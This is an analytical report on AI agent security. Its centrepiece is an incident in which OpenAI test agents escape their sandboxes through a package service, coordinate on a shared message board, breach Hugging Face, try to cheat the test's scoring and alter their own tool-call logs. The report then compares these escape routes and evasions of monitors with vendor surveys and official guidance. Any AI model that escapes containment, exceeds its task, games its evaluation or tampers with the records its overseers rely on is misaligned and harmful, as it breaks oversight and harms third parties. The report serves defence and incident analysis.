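In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, computing environments isolated from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems. They escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

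Two detailed accounts appeared in August. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

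#### The service inside the boundary

The agents needed to install software packages. Instead of letting them fetch packages from the internet, OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, many of them through one shared credential. An agent's permissions covered only its own sandbox, its assigned target and the package service. But the service was a confused deputy. It had network access that the agents lacked, and an agent could reach whatever it could get the service to contact.

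Little else restrained the agents. OpenAI had turned off its production filters for dangerous cyber activity so the test would measure what the models could really do. Each agent had instructions to use one specified flaw in its target. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and joined it anyway.

The boundary had begun to fail two months earlier. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on the package service, using only the access OpenAI had given them. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through the service, and by 26 June others had gained administrator rights over it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue.

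The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI's staff discovered the administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the service, blocked the flawed functions and took away the shared credential. Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and soon exploited a different, previously unknown flaw.

On 9 July, an agent tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through the package service, because the network rule applied only to direct connections. By the standard of Anderson's panel, the package service was therefore part of the security mechanism, and it was much too complex to test completely.

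Narrower permissions on that service would not have been enough. Wijk and colleagues note that agents could run their message board with the minimal permissions needed to install a package. The service did not keep the agents separate from each other. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Giving each agent its own copy of the service would have removed the message board, but not the flaws that let agents reach the internet.

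#### Inside Hugging Face

The agents found 14 users' credentials already exposed in a public dataset and combined such credentials with flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. Within 13 hours of first running code on one machine, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production machines in all and downloaded four private code repositories.

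Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, lists broad privileges, long-lived credentials and a shared administrative identity among the weaknesses that made this possible in *17,600 Actions*. OpenAI's report describes one agent that took a temporary credential from a production machine and used it to read information about that machine. When the agent tried to list other resources or read stored secrets, Hugging Face's system refused. The refusal limited what the agent could do with the stolen credential, but it didn't contain the attack, because other agents got much further with broader credentials.

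The loss was modest for an intrusion this deep. The agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, according to an account relayed in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked so that they could cheat it. An attacker with the same access and different aims could have done far more harm, so the small loss is weak evidence of how well Hugging Face had set its permissions.

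#### Who stopped it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort through its security alerts. It then revoked credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and, on 13 July, cut off the agents' access. The attack had already slowed because a large share of the agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues don't know.

OpenAI stopped the tests only on 19 and 20 July, after an alert about activity in its own systems. Earlier on 19 July, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the earlier alerts, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts that reading in its title. On this reading, the simplest control was to stop the run, which OpenAI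 could already have done on 27 June.

Guardrails hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face gave the attack logs to commercial models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Ordinary utility tests can easily miss such over-blocking because they rarely include a security team responding to an emergency.

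#### Would filters have prevented it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its released products would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, its production instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the original level. OpenAI also ran an automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The company says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

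These results are plausible. Wijk and colleagues also think it likely that the cyber filters would have blocked many of the actions, though they did not assess the question. But OpenAI's claim that its filters would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe is weaker than it first appears, because the test requires writing exploits. A filter that blocks all of that work can't distinguish the hacking OpenAI requested from hacking it didn't request.

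A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after the reviewer blocked it. In July, the agents repeatedly found another route after a refusal. Reducing the number of attackers a hundredfold would have left about seven of the 700. Seven agents might have achieved much less, since the attack depended on many of them sharing discoveries, but one agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers. An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did so effectively in June.

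Most of OpenAI's fixes restricted access. It removed the package service from this environment, reduced the number of outside addresses that research systems may contact, and put two independent network barriers around high-risk agents, so that a flaw in one would not be enough to let an agent out. It is also extending its monitoring and advises others never to assume that any single control is fully robust.

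### The four cases compared

| | EchoLeak | Replit | Salesloft Drift | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity in use | The employee's | The coding agent's, inside the user's project | Drift's, through stolen tokens | A shared package-service credential, then other people's leaked credentials |
| What it could reach | The employee's mail, files and chats | The live database, with write access | Customer records at hundreds of organisations | The package service and, through it, the internet |
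| Instruction or filter | Injection classifier and link redaction | Code freeze and an order to show changes first | None that the thieves' requests passed through | Task instructions; production filters were off |
| What gave way first | The classifier | The instruction | Security of Salesloft's development platform | The package service inside the isolation boundary |
| What stopped the loss | Researchers' report and Microsoft's fix; no known theft | Recovery of the data | Revocation of tokens, after most of the theft | Hugging Face cut access; many runs had already ended |
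| Control most likely to have changed the outcome | A block on sending data to unapproved addresses | Separate development and production databases | Narrower tokens, export limits and tokens tied to Salesloft's servers | A second, independent network barrier, or stopping the tests in June |

Every entry in the last row except the decision to stop the tests is a form of access control, but only some are examples of least privilege. Separate databases and narrower Drift tokens would have limited access more closely to what was needed. In the EchoLeak case, each permission was reasonable on its own, and the danger came from the combination. In OpenAI's sandbox, the written permissions were already fairly narrow, but flawed software gave the agents more access than those permissions allowed. Trimming agents' permissions alone would have addressed two of the four cases well.

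No filter or permission fully ended any of the four incidents. People ended them by fixing the software, restoring data, revoking tokens or cutting connections, and how quickly they acted made a large difference. Lemkin got his data back, while Salesloft's customers could revoke a token but could not retrieve records that thieves had already copied.

### What incident reports cannot show

That pattern comes partly from how incidents become public. When a filter blocks a hostile email or a database rejects an agent's delete command, there is usually nothing to announce. According to OpenAI's report, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service on 8 May. Outsiders know about that failed attempt only because later ones succeeded and the company investigated.

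Counting reported incidents can be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 attacks reach agents with a good filter and broad access, and another 1,000 reach agents with narrow access and no filter. The filter stops 950 attacks, but the other 50 cause large losses and make the news. All 1,000 attacks on the second group succeed, but each exposes only one record and goes unreported. The news would then include 50 filter failures and no failures of narrow access, even though the filter stopped 95% of attacks and narrow access stopped none.

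Narrow access may still have been the better choice in that example, because its losses were small, but the published incidents could not establish this. Large losses almost always involve broad access, because an agent can only lose what it can reach. Likewise, any filter in a report of a successful attack must have failed at least once.

People's reasons for publishing also skew the record in other ways. Security firms attract customers by publishing clever attacks, even when nobody has lost anything, so flaws like EchoLeak are probably better documented than ordinary permission mistakes. The Replit case became famous because a well-known user posted about it while it was happening. A company whose own agent deletes its data has little reason to report it.

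#### Who tells the story

Most of what the public knows about the causes of these incidents comes from people with a stake in the explanation. In its first alert, Salesloft urged customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security. In the Replit case, Lemkin was an angry customer and Masad was defending his product. Much of the later coverage relies on their posts, so there are fewer independent accounts of the deletion than articles about it. The *SaaStr* page in the AI Incident Database, a collection of such cases, cautiously states that the agent "reportedly" deleted the database.

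The Hugging Face incident has better evidence than the other three, but OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first failures in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

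The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it neither confirms nor refutes the company's claims about filters. The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, as many were millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the records. They warn that Sol made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

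The two reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents tampered with the records used for monitoring. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had altered the records of their own tool calls, though only in small tests. The two statements may refer to different logs or different runs, and a company that plans to rely on a model reading such records would need to know whether they do.

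Accounts also change as investigations proceed. Hugging Face's first disclosure described an autonomous attacker running on an unknown model. OpenAI identified its own models five days later. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists later updates, including a statement that Astra, OpenAI's next model, was not involved. The technical report then added that another model from Astra's family had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and thinks the investigations could take weeks or months.

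#### Failures out of how many?

To compare two controls from incidents, a researcher would need to know how many agents run with each control, what those agents can reach and how often anyone attacks them, but no such data exist. Calculating a failure rate from the 700 organisations in the Drift case would require knowing how many others had connected an AI product to their customer records without trouble. Similarly, one deleted database at Replit would be much more alarming if users ran a thousand similar projects that month than if they ran a million.

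Of the reported incidents, the Hugging Face incident comes closest to providing a failure rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them, at most about 6%, used the message board. Among 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. These agents had their filters off, and many faced tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An ordinary support agent works under very different conditions, so its failure rate could be far lower and can't be estimated from this case.

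Surveys avoid part of the problem by asking organisations about unpublished incidents, but they capture only what respondents noticed and are willing to admit. The number of public reports is a poor substitute. It could double next year because agents had become less reliable, or just because companies were running twice as many of them.

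## Surveys of organisations and official security advice

A survey of organisations reported by the security company Teleport in February 2026 found that those whose AI systems had too much access were about 4.5 times as likely to have had an AI-related incident as those that limited access to what the task needed. This large difference favours access control, but the survey can't show how much of it is due to limiting access.

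### Where the 4.5 comes from

Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 security leaders by telephone in December 2025 for Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). They worked at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees, and were based in the US, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

The interviewers asked how much access each organisation's AI systems had compared with what a person would get for the same task. About half (51%) said the AI had slightly more, and another 19% said significantly more. Of the organisations Teleport classed as having "over-privileged" AI, 76% had an incident, compared with 17% of those whose AI had access appropriate to its task.

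Teleport did not publish the questionnaire, the sizes of the two groups or a definition of an incident. The sizes can be guessed from its other figures. If the over-privileged group is the 70% who said the AI had more access than a person, it contains about 144 organisations and the other group about 61. The combined incident rate would then be 58%, close to the 59% that Teleport reports for the whole sample. On that assumption, about 109 of the 144 organisations and 10 of the 61 had incidents. With random samples of that size, the true ratio between the two groups' incident rates could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

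The overall 59% combines the 35% who confirmed an incident with the 24% who only suspected one. The 76% must also include suspected incidents, because 109 confirmed cases would be more than half of the whole sample, not 35%. Without a definition, an incident could be a stolen database or a wrong setting that an engineer fixed a minute later. Teleport also defined "AI in infrastructure" broadly, including incident detection and communication between machines, so some of the systems may have little in common with an LLM agent.

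The question about access doesn't quite measure least privilege either. A program that sorts security alerts for a whole company may need more access than any one analyst has. Conversely, an AI system with the same access as an engineer would apparently count as properly limited, even if the engineer's permissions were far too broad.

In its press release, Teleport (2026) claimed that over-privileged organisations had "4.5x more security incidents". The published rates count organisations with at least one incident, so an organisation with one incident counts the same as one with fifty. They also don't include the size of any loss, which is what narrow access should reduce most. Teleport published no separate incident rates for organisations with and without filters, so the survey can't show whether access control or filters work better.

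### Other explanations for the gap

Teleport sells software that controls access to infrastructure, so it had an interest in the result, and it chose which comparisons to highlight. Its figures may still be accurate. It calls access the most predictive factor it found, but it published no analysis that tests access and the other factors together.

The same person described both the access and the incidents in a single interview. After an incident, a security leader may judge the AI's permissions too broad, while a leader at a firm with the same permissions and no incident may see nothing wrong with them. People who already worry about excessive access may also suspect incidents more readily. Both tendencies would widen the gap. Firms that cut back access after an incident would narrow it, because they would now be in the least-privilege group but still report the incident. One round of interviews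 can't establish whether the access or the incidents came first.

People's impressions of their agents' permissions are also unreliable. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* describes another vendor-backed survey, in which 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. But only 32.7% said they limited agents' access to what the task required, and nearly 11% said they gave an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it.

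Firms that limit access carefully may also test their agents more thoroughly or keep them away from risky work, and either habit could prevent incidents. The most obvious alternative explanation is how much a firm uses AI, because using it for many jobs requires granting more access and also creates more opportunities for something to go wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that heavy users of AI have an 80% chance of an incident and light users a 20% chance, regardless of what access they grant.

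| | Over-privileged AI | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 88 of 110 firms had an incident (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Light users | 6 of 30 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All firms | 94 of 140 (67%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

Within each row of users, access makes no difference to the incident rate. The over-privileged firms have more than twice the incident rate overall because most of them are heavy users, which is an example of confounding.

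This example produces a gap of 37 percentage points, compared with Teleport's 59. For extent of use alone to produce Teleport's whole gap, heavy users would have to be at least 4.5 times as likely as light users to have an incident, and heavy use would have to be at least 4.5 times as common among over-privileged firms as among other firms. Those conditions are demanding, so use alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain a good part of it. Hindsight and general carefulness could also contribute.

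Teleport explains another of its results this way. The incident rate was 84% in financial services and 40% in retail. Teleport says that financial firms are more likely to be further along in adopting AI, and that the higher rate doesn't make them inherently less secure. It also found a 72% incident rate among organisations confident in their AI deployments, compared with 33% for the rest. Confidence is unlikely to cause many incidents directly, but confident firms may well use AI for more things, as could firms that grant more access.

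A better survey would compare firms that use agents to a similar extent, count incidents per agent and ask what each incident cost. It would also record what access the agent had before each incident, ideally from system logs instead of the respondent's memory.

### The control that few organisations choose

A larger survey by Illumio asked 1,100 IT and security decision-makers which controls their organisations rely on. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports the results. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems to stop breaches from spreading, so it also benefits when companies worry about access.

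Most respondents to Illumio's survey agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they were asked to name their two main controls for AI, explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter. Guardrails, meaning instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, ranked near the top, along with human oversight and containment from outside.

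These two answers conflict less than they seem to. Few security professionals believe that anyone can predict every threat, so the first statement is easy to agree with, and agreeing with it doesn't imply that permissions work better than filters. Respondents could choose only two controls in the second question, so a firm with strict permissions could still have named two others. Containment from outside can also be access control, for instance when a network blocks an agent from reaching a database. The quarter is therefore not the share of firms that limit access.

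Raghu Nandakumara, Illumio's vice president of industry strategy, attributes the low ranking to the difficulty of deciding what a new agent should be allowed to do and to reluctance to interrupt the work that made it useful. He says companies plan to tighten permissions once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". The survey didn't measure this, but his interpretation fits the difficulty that researchers had in writing permissions for tasks whose steps they couldn't foresee.

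Other answers suggest that firms are granting authority faster than they can supervise it. Seventy per cent let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. Firms that cannot do this may not know which permissions an agent uses, which makes it hard to remove the unused ones.

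Three in four organisations had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an AI system had connected to something without security approval, and similar shares reported that one had read data it shouldn't have or started an action nobody had approved. The overall share is higher than Teleport's 59%, but it includes warning signs, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that incidents have increased.

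Nandakumara advises companies to start with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would harm them most, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those. That way, they don't have to write a complete policy for every agent before protecting any of them.

### What security bodies put first

Government agencies and professional bodies have to advise organisations before better measurements exist. Their guidance is based on expert judgement, and most of it prioritises limiting access.

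CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cyber security agency, announced joint guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), calls strict adherence to least privilege "critical" because an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The agencies expect controls on input only to "partially mitigate" many common risks. They never compare the two directly, but their wording implies that they rank least privilege higher.

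One of the agencies' hypothetical cases shows why they put access first. A company lets an agent that installs software updates write to almost any file. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might need. A filter could easily let this through as routine maintenance. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

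They also want a central policy engine to check identity and authorisation at every request. In another of their examples, a company checks a support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who has compromised one of the agent's components then uses those permissions to reach sensitive account functions.

A September 2026 guide from the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) is more explicit. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes the guide's principle that "The model is never the control". The guide calls "default-deny", which blocks any tool call that the rules don't permit, the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. Help Net Security adds that this check holds when the other controls fail, even if the model is misbehaving. This is true only for calls that the rules forbid,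 so a harmful call that they permit would still go through.

AWS has a commercial interest in this advice. Four of the guide's five contributors work for the company, and one of the two policy tools it recommends, Cedar, originated there. AWS's own summary, *Agentic security*, also promotes three of the company's monitoring and security products. However, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no such product to sell, similarly favours fixed rules outside the model.

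David C, writing for that centre, advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call, and to consider the worst that could happen. If the organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after adding protections, an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job. The joint guidance goes further and advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The agencies evidently don't trust access control enough to recommend agents for sensitive work, even when permissions are narrow and filters are added.

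### Why they still ask for filters

None of these bodies recommends access control alone. The joint guidance calls for overlapping layers, so that no single failure compromises the whole system, and for controls at every point where information enters or leaves it. It recommends prompt-injection filters, checks on what tools return, and a second agent that compares new tasks with the organisation's policy before the first agent acts.

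The SANS and AWS guide recommends filters mainly for removing personal data from what an agent sends out. It also recommends keeping backups that the agent's credentials can't reach, so that an agent with permission to delete live data can't delete the backups too. If an agent crosses a set limit, the guide says, software should suspend it without waiting for a person to confirm. These measures limit the loss from harmful actions that both the filter and the permissions allowed.

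David C accepts that some products can make prompt injection less likely, but warns buyers about any that claim to "stop" it. In another post, AWS describes AI-specific controls as additions to ordinary security, not replacements for it.

The agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it might appear. David C's employer helped to write the joint guidance, so those two sources are not independent. None of the bodies reports an experiment comparing filters with permissions. The joint guidance warns that many methods for evaluating agent security are still immature, and that slight changes in wording can affect the results. The controlled tests and the older theory of computer security, which these experts know well, are better support for putting access control first.

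### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far left most of its questions about agent security unanswered. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. They asked separately which controls help prevent prompt injection and which limit its effects afterwards. They also asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions aren't fully predictable at deployment.

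Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST take a firmer position in *Back to the Future*, a later NIST post that draws on the public's comments. They write that "model-only" guardrails are not yet fully equipped for the security problems that agents create. Most of their advice concerns familiar weaknesses such as shared passwords, long-lived keys and broad roles.

Some technical remedies already exist. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, allows much more detailed permissions than an ordinary scope, such as permission to make one payment of a stated amount to one account. Another extension ties a token to a secret key, so a thief cannot use the token without the key. Both extensions help only if someone adopts them and sets them up correctly.

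Fisher and Galluzzo also point out that least privilege may not be enough, because even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may gain more access by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten credential, as OpenAI's agents did on their way to Hugging Face. A company therefore has to remove stray credentials from every system an agent might reach, as well as narrowing the agent's permissions.

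The joint guidance and the SANS and AWS guide both require a person to approve high-impact actions, while NIST warns against relying too heavily on approval because of approval fatigue. These positions are compatible if permissions and automatic checks settle nearly all requests, leaving only a few for a person to consider.

The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which announces a talk he is due to give on 10 November about the project's next steps. NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still accepting more, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST plans to build working examples from commercial products and publish a practical guide. The first version will cover agents that companies run themselves, but not those from untrusted outside sources.
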